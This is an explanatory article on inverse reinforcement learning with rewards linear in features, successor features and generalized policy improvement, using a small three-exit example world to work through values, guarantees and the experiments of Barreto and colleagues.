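# Successor features and inverse reinforcement learning with rewards linear in learned features

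## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward, or a policy that would earn it, from demonstrated behaviour, such as recordings of a driver or a robot operator. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Most early IRL methods, and several recent ones, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a situation, such as which lane a car is in or how far away the next car is.

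Successor features predict how much of each feature a policy will accumulate in the future. They extend the successor representation, which Peter Dayan described in 1993. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the dot product of its successor features and the weights. IRL methods that use successor features often learn the underlying features with a neural network, whereas earlier work relied on hand-chosen features.

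### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning models the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or to each transition between states.

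Rewards that arrive later count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on. An agent that knows these values can improve its policy by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that alternates this greedy step with re-estimating the values, and they say that many reinforcement learning algorithms use the same principles.

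State occupancy also matters for imitation. A policy's occupancy of a state is the discounted time it spends there, which is the probability of being in the state at the start, plus γ times the probability of being in it one step later, plus γ² times the probability two steps later, and so on. Two policies with the same occupancy for every state have the same expected return under any reward that depends only on the state.

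### A world with three exits

A world with six states is small enough to work all of this out by hand. The agent starts in S, where action a leads to X and action b leads to Y. From X it can end at T1 or T3, and from Y only at T2. Each transition has two features, with values (1, 0) on entering T1, (0, 1) on entering T2, (0.8, 0.8) on entering T3 and (0, 0) otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

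The reward for a transition is the dot product of its features φ and a weight vector w, or w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂. The demonstrator has weights (1, 1), so entering T3 gives a reward of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. It moves from S to X to T3. The move into T3 comes one step after the start, so the discount of 0.9 applies once and the return is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44.

| Route | Features at the end state | Return, weights (1, 1) | Return, weights (1, 0) |
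|---|---|---|---|
| S, X, T1 | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| S, X, T3 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| S, Y, T2 | (0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under the demonstrator's policy and weights, action a in S has value 1.44 and action b has value 0.9. In X, where no delay remains, ending at T3 has value 1.6 and ending at T1 has value 1. Counting only the states where the agent still has to act, the demonstrator's occupancy is 1 in S, 0.9 in X and 0 in Y. Multiplying each occupancy by the reward for the action taken there and summing gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, the same as the value of action a in S.

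The last column of the table is for an agent whose reward depends only on the first feature. In the same world, it would end at T1. An observer sees which exit an agent takes and must infer the reward weights from it.

### Copying actions, matching behaviour, recovering the reward

In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) distinguish between using demonstrations for imitation, explanation and transfer. They point out that an application may need the learned policy, the learned reward, or both.

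Behaviour cloning, the most direct approach, treats the recording as labelled examples, with states as inputs and actions as outputs, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. The learner never has to act in the environment while it trains, but it needs to know the demonstrator's actions. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* that this requirement rules out videos, motion-capture data and any demonstration given through controls different from the learner's. A recording of states without actions is called a state-only demonstration.

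Cloning also gives little guidance in states that the demonstrator never visited. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. Their simplest baseline repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where the recordings contained one and moved at random elsewhere. Two other baselines applied one rule throughout each region, copying either the demonstrator's most frequent action there or the whole mix of actions. Their own method, which looked for weights on 64 features, one per region, came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. The cell-by-cell baseline needed far more, and the region baselines never reached that level, because no single rule per region could express the demonstrator's policy. The comparison favoured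 the reward-based method, which had the right features and an exact planner with a model of how the grid responded to each action, while the baselines had only the recordings.

A more ambitious aim is to match the demonstrator's long-run behaviour. The learner acts in the environment and adjusts its policy until its occupancy resembles the demonstrator's. If the policy drifts into unfamiliar states, its occupancy differs from the demonstrator's, and the learner can correct the drift. Jain and colleagues credit such IRL methods with being more robust than cloning, particularly when demonstrations are few. However, these methods require interaction with the environment, and many modern versions also require demanding adversarial training, in which an adversary keeps proposing new rewards.

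Neither aim requires the learner to know what the demonstrator wanted. In the small world, a learner that always goes S, X, T3 has cloned the actions and matched the occupancy perfectly, and it earns 1.44 without estimating the weights. Recovering the reward is a further aim, and its main use is transfer. Suppose we add a new exit from Y with features (0.3, 1.4). Under the demonstrator's weights, the new route returns 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, which is more than 1.44, so the demonstrator would now go through Y. A clone would still go to T3, but a learner that had inferred the weights (1, 1) would switch to the new route. A learner that had inferred (2, 1), which explains the original route just as well, would keep going to T3 because it would value T3 at 2.16 and the new exit at 1.8.

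A reward transfers well if it is the right one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says only that another agent can use a learned reward unchanged if it shares the environment and the goals, and that the reward remains a useful basis if the new problem differs mildly, for example by having additional states. Abbeel and Ng go further and describe the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a view that they call a founding presupposition of reinforcement learning. But they say that their own algorithm may not recover the reward function. Their guarantee is about performance, and it depends on matching the demonstrator's feature totals, the expected discounted sum of each feature over a run.

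Researchers use the term inverse reinforcement learning for two aims. Abdulhai and colleagues use it to mean identifying a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Jain and colleagues use it to mean deriving behaviour from demonstrations by interacting with the environment, and their method never learns an explicit reward function.

### Features chosen by hand

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for Markov decision processes. For a small, finite world they worked with a table that holds a separate reward for every state. A table is no use when the number of states is very large or infinite, and for that case they approximated the reward by a linear function. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the formula as

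R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s),

where the φᵢ are feature functions that a person supplies and the αᵢ are the weights that the algorithm has to find. A designer might, for instance, replace the record of a car's position at every moment with its average speed.

Abbeel and Ng used driving to explain why they chose the same form. A driver trades off a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. These considerations are easy enough to list, but Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could state the weights with any confidence, even though they could both drive. Engineers in industry had also told them that in practice people adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. They therefore have the designer list the considerations and use demonstrations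 to determine how much each one counts.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator with 15 features. Five recorded which lane or verge the car was on, and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice", which put avoiding collisions first, to "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style, but only as judged by eye, since there was no true reward to score them against. The learned weight on collisions was about −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. These signs match the driving styles, but the theory guarantees nothing about individual weights, so they don't prove that the method found what the driver wanted.

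In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used hand-chosen features to infer a reward from the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces and modelled the area's roads as a decision process with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment. They described each route with 22 features: the miles driven on each kind of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. On held-out trips, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. The share of trips with at least 90% of the distance matched was 53%, up from 43% for the fastest-route model. Travel time alone therefore accounted for most of the drivers' choices, and the other features improved the predictions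 moderately.

In the Pittsburgh study, using one weight per state would have required estimating more than 300,000 weights from the same recordings, which would have provided no evidence about a street where no taxi had driven. With 22 shared features, a driver's behaviour on one arterial road helps estimate the reward of every similar road. The number of demonstrations that suffices for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also falls when there are fewer features, since it grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their grid experiment, the learner needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which regions carried a reward.

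Inferring a reward this way requires adequate features. The span of the features is the set of reward functions that some choice of weights can produce, and the learner cannot recover a reward outside it, however many demonstrations it sees. If we remove the second feature from the small world, the remaining feature is 1 at T1, 0.8 at T3 and 0 at T2. Any positive weight then makes T1 the best exit, any negative weight makes T2 the best, and a weight of zero makes all three equal. No weight makes T3 the single best exit, although the demonstrator goes there.

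### Features learned from data

Abbeel and Ng thought the linear assumption was not very restrictive if the features were rich enough, and noted that a separate feature for every state and action would allow any reward. That would bring back the problem of too many weights. They ended by calling automatic feature construction and selection an important open problem.

The difficulty is worse when the observations are camera images or long lists of joint angles, because it is hard to say which numbers matter. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that people infer goals from behaviour by drawing on experience. Someone who sees a person walk towards a wall will guess that the person means to turn off the light, and is unlikely to consider that they just want to stand there. Their method therefore learns its features by training on earlier tasks with known rewards, before using any demonstrations. Jain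 and colleagues have no such tasks and instead learn the features during imitation, from the learner's own experience.

Either way, the designer no longer has to list what the demonstrator might care about, but the weights lose their plain meaning. In the small world, a learning algorithm could just as well arrive at the sum and difference of the original features. T1 would then have (1, 1), T2 (1, −1) and T3 (1.6, 0). The demonstrator's reward can still be expressed, with weights (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the span and every return in the table stay the same. A reader can learn something about a driver from a weight of −0.08 on collisions, but very little from a weight on the seventh output of a neural network until someone has found out what that output tracks.

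Learned features can also leave out something the reward depends on, and the omission is harder to spot because the features are encoded in a network. A person who knows the task can read a hand-written list and notice that pedestrians are missing. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can in general ensure that the features' span contains the demonstrator's reward without privileged information about that reward. They posit that features trained to tell many different behaviours apart will be rich enough, and they offer their experimental results as support.

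## Successor features

### Counting visits to future states

An agent that has learned the value of every state under one reward has to learn the values again when the reward changes, because each value combines where the policy leads with how much reward lies there, and the agent can't separate the two. The successor representation records only where the policy leads. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* as a way of describing states to a learning algorithm. He argued that the more similar two states' successors are, the more similar their descriptions should be, so that what an agent learns about one state carries over to the other.

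For a policy π, the successor representation is a table with a row for each current state s and a column for each future state s′. The entry is the expected discounted number of visits to s′:

M^π(s, s′) = E[1(s₁ = s′) + γ1(s₂ = s′) + γ²1(s₃ = s′) + … | s₀ = s],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, use this form, which starts counting at the next state. Other papers also count the current state and time their rewards to match.

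In the small world, the policy that is optimal under weights (1, 0) goes from S to X to T1. Its row for S has 1 under X, 0.9 under T1 and 0 everywhere else. To get the value of S, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward for entering that state and adds up the results. A reward of 1 at T1 gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the reward at T1 rises to 5, the agent can use the same row to get 4.5, without further experience of the world.

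If T is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, the table is T + γT² + γ²T³ + …, which equals T(I − γT)⁻¹. An agent that doesn't know T can learn the table from experience by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains a prediction to match the next observation plus the discounted next prediction. The table has an entry for every pair of states, so it works for six states but is impractical when the states are camera images.

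### From states to features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count of visits to each state with a discounted total of each feature. The successor features of a state s and action a under a policy π are

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … | s, a],

where φ₀ is the feature vector of the first transition, φ₁ that of the second, and so on. The agent takes action a first and follows π from then on. The result has one entry per feature, however many states there are.

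Now suppose that the expected reward for every transition is r = φ·w. The action value is by definition

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s, a].

Replacing each reward with its features and weights gives

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + … | s, a].

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and they are not random, so they also factor out of the expectation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … | s, a]·w.

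The expectation that remains is the definition of the successor features, so

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

The value now depends on the policy and the environment only through ψ, and on the reward only through w. This factoring requires w to stay the same across states and throughout a run. ψ includes the discount factor γ, so changing γ requires a new ψ.

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) describes successor features as a strict generalization of a value function, because they predict a total for every feature instead of a single total for reward. The paper's example is a maze of coloured cells in which the features are the amounts of red, green and blue in the current cell. For a policy that always moves left, a map of the successor features looks like the maze with its colours smeared to the right, up to the nearest wall. A cell to the right of a green patch has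 a high green total because the agent will soon pass through the patch.

In the small world, the policy that is optimal under weights (1, 0) has these successor features in S:

- Action a leads to X with features (0, 0), and the policy then enters T1 with features (1, 0) one step later. The total is ψ(S, a) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0).
- Action b leads to Y with features (0, 0), and the next move enters T2 with features (0, 1). The total is ψ(S, b) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.9).

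One dot product per action then gives the values under any weights. The last column shows the highest return any policy can achieve from S.

| Weights | ψ(S, a)·w | ψ(S, b)·w | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (2, −1) | 1.80 | −0.90 | 1.80 |
| (1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.44 |

In the first three rows, the better of the two actions already achieves the best possible return. Under the demonstrator's weights, (1, 1), neither action does, because the stored policy never goes to T3.

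### Training the predictions

Successor features obey a Bellman equation, which relates the prediction at one step to the prediction at the next:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action that π takes in s′. Each entry of the vector has its own copy of the equation, in which the feature plays the part of the reward. Barreto and colleagues point out that, in principle, any reinforcement learning method can therefore compute ψ.

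To train a neural network, one turns the equation into a loss. For a recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, the TD loss is

L = ‖φ(s, a, s′) + γψ_old(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖²,

averaged over many transitions. The first two terms are the target. They use an older copy of the network, ψ_old, that stays fixed during the update, and at the end of a run the next prediction is zero. The transitions may come from a different policy, as long as a′ is the action that π would choose.

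During training, information spreads backwards from the exits. Suppose that all predictions in the small world start at zero and each update moves a prediction halfway to its target. On the first run from S through X to T1, the prediction in S stays at (0, 0) because its target is zero, and the prediction in X rises to (0.5, 0). On the second run, the target in S is 0.9 × (0.5, 0) = (0.45, 0), so its prediction moves to (0.225, 0). With repeated runs, the prediction in S approaches (0.9, 0).

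Barreto and colleagues trained networks in this way for a simulated robot arm with two joints. Each of the 12 features measured how close the tip of the arm was to a different target position. For any state, a network predicted all 12 totals for each of nine actions. To stabilize training, they refreshed the older copy only once every 1,000 steps.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) treats successor features as many predictions learned from a single trajectory, and bounds the error in the resulting values for all reward weights at once. The bound grows in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. For example, if each entry of ψ(S, a) is within 0.05 of the truth, the action's value is within 0.1 under weights (1, 1) and within 0.15 under (2, −1).

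Some methods train ψ without comparing the vectors entry by entry. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, use the ordinary value error, which compares ψ·w with the observed reward plus the discounted next value. For any one set of weights, this error constrains only the dot product. With weights (1, 0), predictions of (0, 0.9) and (0, 0) for action b both give a value of zero, so they have the same loss even though they predict different future amounts of the second feature. The network also takes w as an input, so its predictions can vary with the weights. But evaluating the same ψ under new weights requires every entry to be right.

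### Fitting the weights to observed rewards

If the agent observes rewards, finding w is a regression problem. It looks for the weights that minimize the average of (r − φ·w)² over the transitions it has seen. Barreto and colleagues do this one transition at a time with the update

w ← w + α(r − φ·w)φ,

where α is a small step size. If the predicted reward is too low, the update raises the weights on the features that were present.

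In the small world with the demonstrator's weights, an agent that has entered T1 and T2 and received a reward of 1 each time can solve for w = (1, 1) exactly. An agent that has only entered T3 knows that 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.6, which (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all satisfy. It needs transitions with different mixes of features to determine each weight.

This regression is usually much easier than learning ψ, because it involves single steps rather than long futures. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a continuous world with four rooms, where an agent collects objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 transitions, creating a new task. Within 200 transitions of a new task, the agent had a good approximation of the new reward.

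Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, apply the same idea to safety costs. Their agent has one set of successor features and two sets of weights, one for reward and one for cost, and it trades off predicted reward against predicted cost when it chooses an action. They tested it in a simple two-dimensional maze, which they acknowledge does not represent all the difficulties of modern reinforcement learning. When the costly areas of the maze moved, the agent could refit the weights by supervised learning without retraining the whole network, and it adapted within a few interactions.

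An IRL learner cannot fit the demonstrator's weights this way, since a demonstration contains no rewards.

### One policy and one set of dynamics

Successor features describe the future under a particular policy. Under weights (1, 1), the stored ψ correctly gives the old policy a value of 0.9, but the agent now wants a better policy. In X, it would see immediately that entering T3 is worth 1.6 and entering T1 only 1. In S, however, both actions still have a value of 0.9 under the old ψ, so the agent might go to Y and never benefit from T3. To find out that a is now worth more, the agent has to relearn ψ. Once the policy in X has changed, the Bellman equation gives ψ(S, a) = 0.9 × (0.8, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.72), which raises the value of a to 1.44.

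Carvalho and colleagues call the values an agent gets immediately after the reward changes "a good first guess". They also show that the predictions depend strongly on the policy. In one of their grids, the discounted number of visits to a particular cell is 0.16 under a random policy, which spends most of its time elsewhere, and 0.66 under the optimal policy, which passes through that cell on its way to the goal.

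In the four-room world, Barreto and colleagues measured how much an agent gains by carrying a single ψ from task to task. The agent at first outperformed a method that reuses whole policies from earlier tasks, but both eventually reached the same level. The advantage lasted only when the agent kept the successor features of several policies and chose among them by generalized policy improvement.

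A change in how the world responds to actions also makes ψ wrong, even if the policy and the reward stay the same. Suppose action a now leads to Y one time in five. The correct ψ(S, a) becomes 0.8 × (0.9, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0.9) = (0.72, 0.18). Under weights (1, 0), the value of action a falls from 0.9 to 0.72. Refitting w cannot account for this, because the rewards at the exits have not changed.

In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) tested the problem in a three-by-four grid. They trained a successor-feature network on four versions of the grid, combining a 0.65 or 0.95 probability of moving in the intended direction with a small or larger penalty per step. They then tested it on intermediate settings and gave it the true reward weights. Its value errors were smallest where moves succeeded slightly less than 80% of the time, close to the average of the training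 versions, which suggests that it had learned a blend of the two kinds of dynamics. It chose the optimal action in 86.7% of states on average. Their own method, which also writes the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of features, reached 93.6%. However, in the test it received the true weights for the dynamics, which the older network cannot take as input.

Chua and colleagues studied dynamics that drift gradually. They used a maze where random actions replace the agent's own at a varying rate, and simulated bodies whose mass varies. The reward weights do not track this drift, so the features and successor features have to adapt. The method keeps several linked copies of the successor-feature parameters, some of which change quickly and others slowly. This worked better than applying the same scheme to ordinary action values.

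### Which rewards the features can express

Barreto and colleagues say that the formula r = φ·w "is not restrictive" because they assume nothing about φ. For example, one feature could be the reward itself, with a weight of 1, which would make the formula hold exactly. Girstl and colleagues give the same reason for saying that they make the assumption "without loss of generality".

Both statements are true if one can choose the features after seeing the reward, but doing so defeats the purpose. If the only feature is the reward itself, ψ is the ordinary action value and gives no information about other goals.

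The formula would also hold with a separate feature for every possible transition, much like the one per state and action that Abbeel and Ng considered. Nikulski and colleagues point out that any finite world has an exact linear form of this kind, so the important question is whether a compact one exists. The small world has six states and at most two actions in each, so a complete list would have 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 features, and ψ would again be a count of visits, this time to transitions. Barreto and colleagues observe that only transitions with a non-zero reward need a feature, which would reduce the 72 to three, but this requires knowing in advance where the rewards can be.

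Once the features are fixed, the formula can represent only rewards in their span. Suppose the reward is still 1 at T1 and T2 but is 2 at T3. The two features make the predicted reward at T3 equal to 0.8 times the sum of the weights, so weights that are exactly right at T1 and T2 predict 1.6 at T3. A least-squares fit that counts the three exits equally gives weights of about (1.14, 1.14), which predict 1.14 at T1 and T2 and 1.82 at T3. Even perfect successor features would carry these errors into every value. A third feature that marks T3 would remove them, but the agent would also have to learn that feature's future totals.

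Barreto and colleagues added six more classes of objects, none of which carried a reward, to the four-room world. They also added random noise to the features. Performance fell only gradually in both cases. The features that determined the reward were still present, even if noisy, so the experiment did not test what happens when one is missing.

A missing feature is also hard to add later, because a significant change in φ makes the existing ψ out of date. Girstl and colleagues freeze their feature network after a set number of steps to keep training stable. An agent that observes rewards can check the regression error before it commits to a set of features, but an IRL learner cannot.

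## Generalized policy improvement

The successor features of a policy give its value under any weights, but an agent with new weights also needs a new policy. Ordinary policy improvement takes the action values of one policy and chooses the best action in each state. Generalized policy improvement (GPI), which Barreto and colleagues introduced alongside successor features, does this with a library of stored policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

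π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^πᵢ(s, a).

With successor features, applying the rule takes little computation. Once the agent has the weights w, it computes each value as the dot product ψ^πᵢ(s, a)·w, so a decision takes one dot product per stored policy and action. Barreto and colleagues note that without successor features, the agent would have to re-evaluate every old policy, and could use that effort to train a better one instead.

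In the small world, suppose the library holds the optimal policies for weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first goes from S through X to T1. The second goes from S through Y to T2, but from X it would go to T3, because T1 has none of the second feature. The new weights are (1, 1).

| Action in S | ψ under the policy for (1, 0) | Value | ψ under the policy for (0, 1) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (to X) | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 | (0.72, 0.72) | 1.44 |
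| b (to Y) | (0, 0.9) | 0.90 | (0, 0.9) | 0.90 |

The highest value in the table is 1.44, so the agent takes action a. In X, entering T3 is worth 1.6 and entering T1 is worth 1, so the agent continues to T3 and earns 1.44. If it had chosen one of the two stored policies at the start and followed it throughout, it would have earned 0.9 with either.

The example depends on what the second policy does in X, a state it never visits when starting from S. If it had been trained only on its own route and had ended up choosing T1 in X, action a would have a value of 0.9 under both policies, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a over b.

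### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Barreto and colleagues allows for errors in the stored values. Suppose that every estimated value is within ε of the true one, and that the agent applies the GPI rule to the estimates. Then for every state and action, the resulting policy π satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

With exact values, ε is zero and π does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state.

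To see why, let Q_max(s, a) be the highest value that any stored policy gives to action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a, makes one GPI choice in the next state s′, and then receives the Q_max of that choice as a final payment. Its expected total is

r(s, a) + γE[max_b Q_max(s′, b)].

The best action in s′ is worth at least as much as the action that πᵢ would take there, so the total r(s, a) + γE[max_b Q_max(s′, b)] is at least r(s, a) + γE[Q^πᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))], which is Q^πᵢ(s, a). This holds for every stored policy, so the total is at least Q_max(s, a). Making one GPI choice before using Q_max as the remaining return therefore never lowers the value, and by the same argument neither does making two or more. In the limit the agent uses GPI at every step and its value is Q^π, which is therefore at least Q_max.

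When the values are estimates, each step in this argument can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. The discounted losses over all steps sum to at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Replacing the estimated maximum with the true one adds up to ε, for a total loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The bound for ordinary policy improvement is the same.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 20ε. An error of 0.1 in the values would allow a loss of 2, more than the 1.44 available in the small world. The actual loss there would be zero, because the best action's value is higher than any other's by at least 0.54 in S and 0.6 in X, and errors of 0.1 cannot reverse either choice.

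Overestimates are a particular risk because the rule picks the highest estimate, so a policy whose values are overestimated can determine the action. In their four-room experiments, Barreto and colleagues dealt with this by continuing to train whichever stored successor features had produced the maximum.

GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement when one stored policy is the best in every state. This usually happens when an agent improves a single policy step by step, because the latest version is at least as good as all earlier ones. Storing several policies helps when the reward changes and different old policies are best in different states.

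An agent that does as well as the stored policies may still fall far short of the optimum. Suppose the library holds only the policy for (1, 0), and the new weights are (1, 1.1). In S, action a has value 0.9 and action b has value 0.99, so the agent goes to Y and ends at T2. Theorem 1 holds, since the stored policy would return only 0.9. But going to T3 would have returned 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.88) = 1.512. The agent misses this because the stored policy would go from X to T1, so its successor features for action a don't include T3's features. If the first weight is 1, the agent acts suboptimally with this library whenever the second weight is between 1 and 4. Below 1, the agent goes to X and chooses the better exit there, and above 4, T2 is the best exit. Adding the policy for (0, 1) makes GPI optimal under all weights in this world.

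### Distance to the nearest solved task

Theorem 2 bounds the gap to the optimum. It assumes that each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for some weights wⱼ, and that all tasks have the same features, dynamics and discount factor. For a new task with weights w, the GPI policy satisfies

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where Q* is the optimal value and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The loss is small if the agent has already solved a task with similar weights.

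The proof compares the new task with the nearest stored one. At any step, the two rewards differ by |φ·(w − wⱼ)|, which is at most φ_max × ‖w − wⱼ‖. If two rewards never differ by more than δ, the optimal policy for one loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the other. By Theorem 1, GPI does at least as well on the new task as the stored task's optimal policy, apart from the error term.

The theorem does not guarantee optimal behaviour on a new task, and its bound can be too loose to be informative. In the small world, φ_max is the length of (0.8, 0.8), about 1.13. For the library with both policies and weights (1, 1), the nearest stored weights are 1 away, so the bound on the loss is about 22.6, while the actual loss is zero. For the failure under weights (1, 1.1), the bound is about 24.9 and the actual loss is 0.522.

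Barreto and colleagues suggest that stored tasks could cover the relevant weights closely enough to guarantee performance on all of them. In the small world, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require stored weights within about 0.0044 of any new ones. That would take a very large library, although two policies are enough. Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of how much tasks differ. Weights (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart but have the same optimal policies.

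### The 2017 experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested GPI on a sequence of 250 tasks in their four-room world. Each task had a new reward, drawn between −1 and 1, for each of the three classes of objects, while reaching the goal always gave a reward of 1. They compared GPI with ordinary Q-learning, which started again on every task, and with probabilistic policy reuse. Policy reuse picks one policy per episode, favouring those that have scored well, and mixes that policy's actions with those of the policy it is learning.

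Over 30 runs, the average return with GPI was more than twice that of policy reuse, which was about twice that of Q-learning. GPI's advantage over the other methods began with the second task and became clear from the third, which suggests that it came from transfer. The earlier comparison with a single ψ showed that the lasting part of this advantage depended on GPI.

One version of the agent used features that predicted the reward exactly. Another learned its features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks, and reached good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active across most of the world, which gave the successor features a more frequent training signal than the exact features, which are zero except at an object or the goal.

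The conditions favoured the method. The agent knew when the task changed and could store any number of policies, and the inputs from which it learned features contained enough information to recover the exact features.

In the robot-arm experiment, Barreto and colleagues trained the agent on four target positions, with 200,000 transitions for each, and tested it on eight others. Its return on each training target quickly became near-optimal. While it trained on one target, its performance also improved on all the others, including the eight test targets, for which it had no dedicated policy. However, its 12 features covered the distances to all 12 targets, and the environment supplied the weights. Each test target was therefore a new weighting of quantities that the agent had already learned to predict.

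### Rewards as features

In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to an agent that sees only images. They found that learning the features and the successor features at the same time could be unstable. The successor features predict totals of features that are still changing, and the policies that depend on the successor features determine which data the agent collects for learning the features.

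They solved this by choosing a few base tasks and using those tasks' rewards as the features. Suppose each base reward is a weighted sum of some unknown features φ, so that the vector of base rewards is r = Wφ. If W has as many linearly independent rows as there are features, φ is a linear function of r, so any reward that is linear in φ is also linear in r. With r as the features, each entry of ψ^πᵢ is the ordinary action value of policy πᵢ on one of the base tasks. The agent can train these values on the rewards it observes, so errors in its learned reward model do not affect them.

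The test environment was a 3D room with five objects of each of four types. The agent saw 84-by-84-pixel images from its own viewpoint. Whenever it picked up an object, another of the same type appeared elsewhere. Each episode lasted one minute. A task set one reward per object type, and each base task rewarded one type. After training on the base tasks, the agent faced nine test tasks with other combinations of rewards, including negative rewards, which it had never experienced.

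One version of the agent fitted only the weights for the new task and applied GPI to the stored policies. Another also trained a new policy for the task and added it to the library. The three comparison agents used the same network architecture and learned each test task by Q-learning. One kept the part of the network that processed images and past actions fixed after the base tasks, another continued to train it, and the third started from scratch.

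Over 10 runs per task, the version that only fitted weights performed well almost immediately, though in some tasks the comparison agents eventually matched or overtook it. The version that also trained a new policy started just as quickly, kept improving, and outperformed the other methods in almost all tasks. The new policy added almost nothing when all rewards were positive, and GPI kept switching among the old ones, but the agent relied increasingly on the new policy when some rewards were negative. The old policies had never had to avoid an object, so they were a weaker starting point for those tasks.

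### Rewards outside the span

Theorem 2 requires the new reward to be a weighted sum of the features. In the 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues removed this restriction. Let r be any reward and let rᵢ be a reward within the features' span, such as the closest one. If the agent applies GPI as though the reward were rᵢ, its loss under r is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × (max|r − rᵢ| + min_j max|rᵢ − rⱼ| + ε),

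where rⱼ is the reward of a stored task and each inner maximum runs over all states and actions. The first term is the largest error that the features force on the reward, and the second measures how far the approximated task is from the nearest solved one. If the first term is zero, the result has the same form as Theorem 2.

How much a missing feature matters depends on whether it changes the ranking of the choices. The two features cannot express a reward of 1 at T1 and T2 and 2 at T3. The least-squares weights of about (1.14, 1.14) underestimate T3 but still rank it first, so an agent using GPI over both stored policies goes there and loses nothing. If the reward is instead 1 at T1 and T2 and 0 at T3, the least-squares weights are about (0.44, 0.44), which predict 0.44 at T1 and T2 and 0.70 at T3. The agent goes to T3 and receives no reward, although 0.9 was available. T3 has large amounts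 of both features, so no weights can make T1 and T2 valuable and T3 worthless.

Barreto and colleagues tested this case in the 3D room by replacing the base tasks with a set in which the third and fourth types of object always had equal rewards. The features could no longer express any task in which those two rewards differed. Transfer got worse on some of these tasks, but the effect was generally not strong. The first two types still had their own features, so the features could still express much of the reward.

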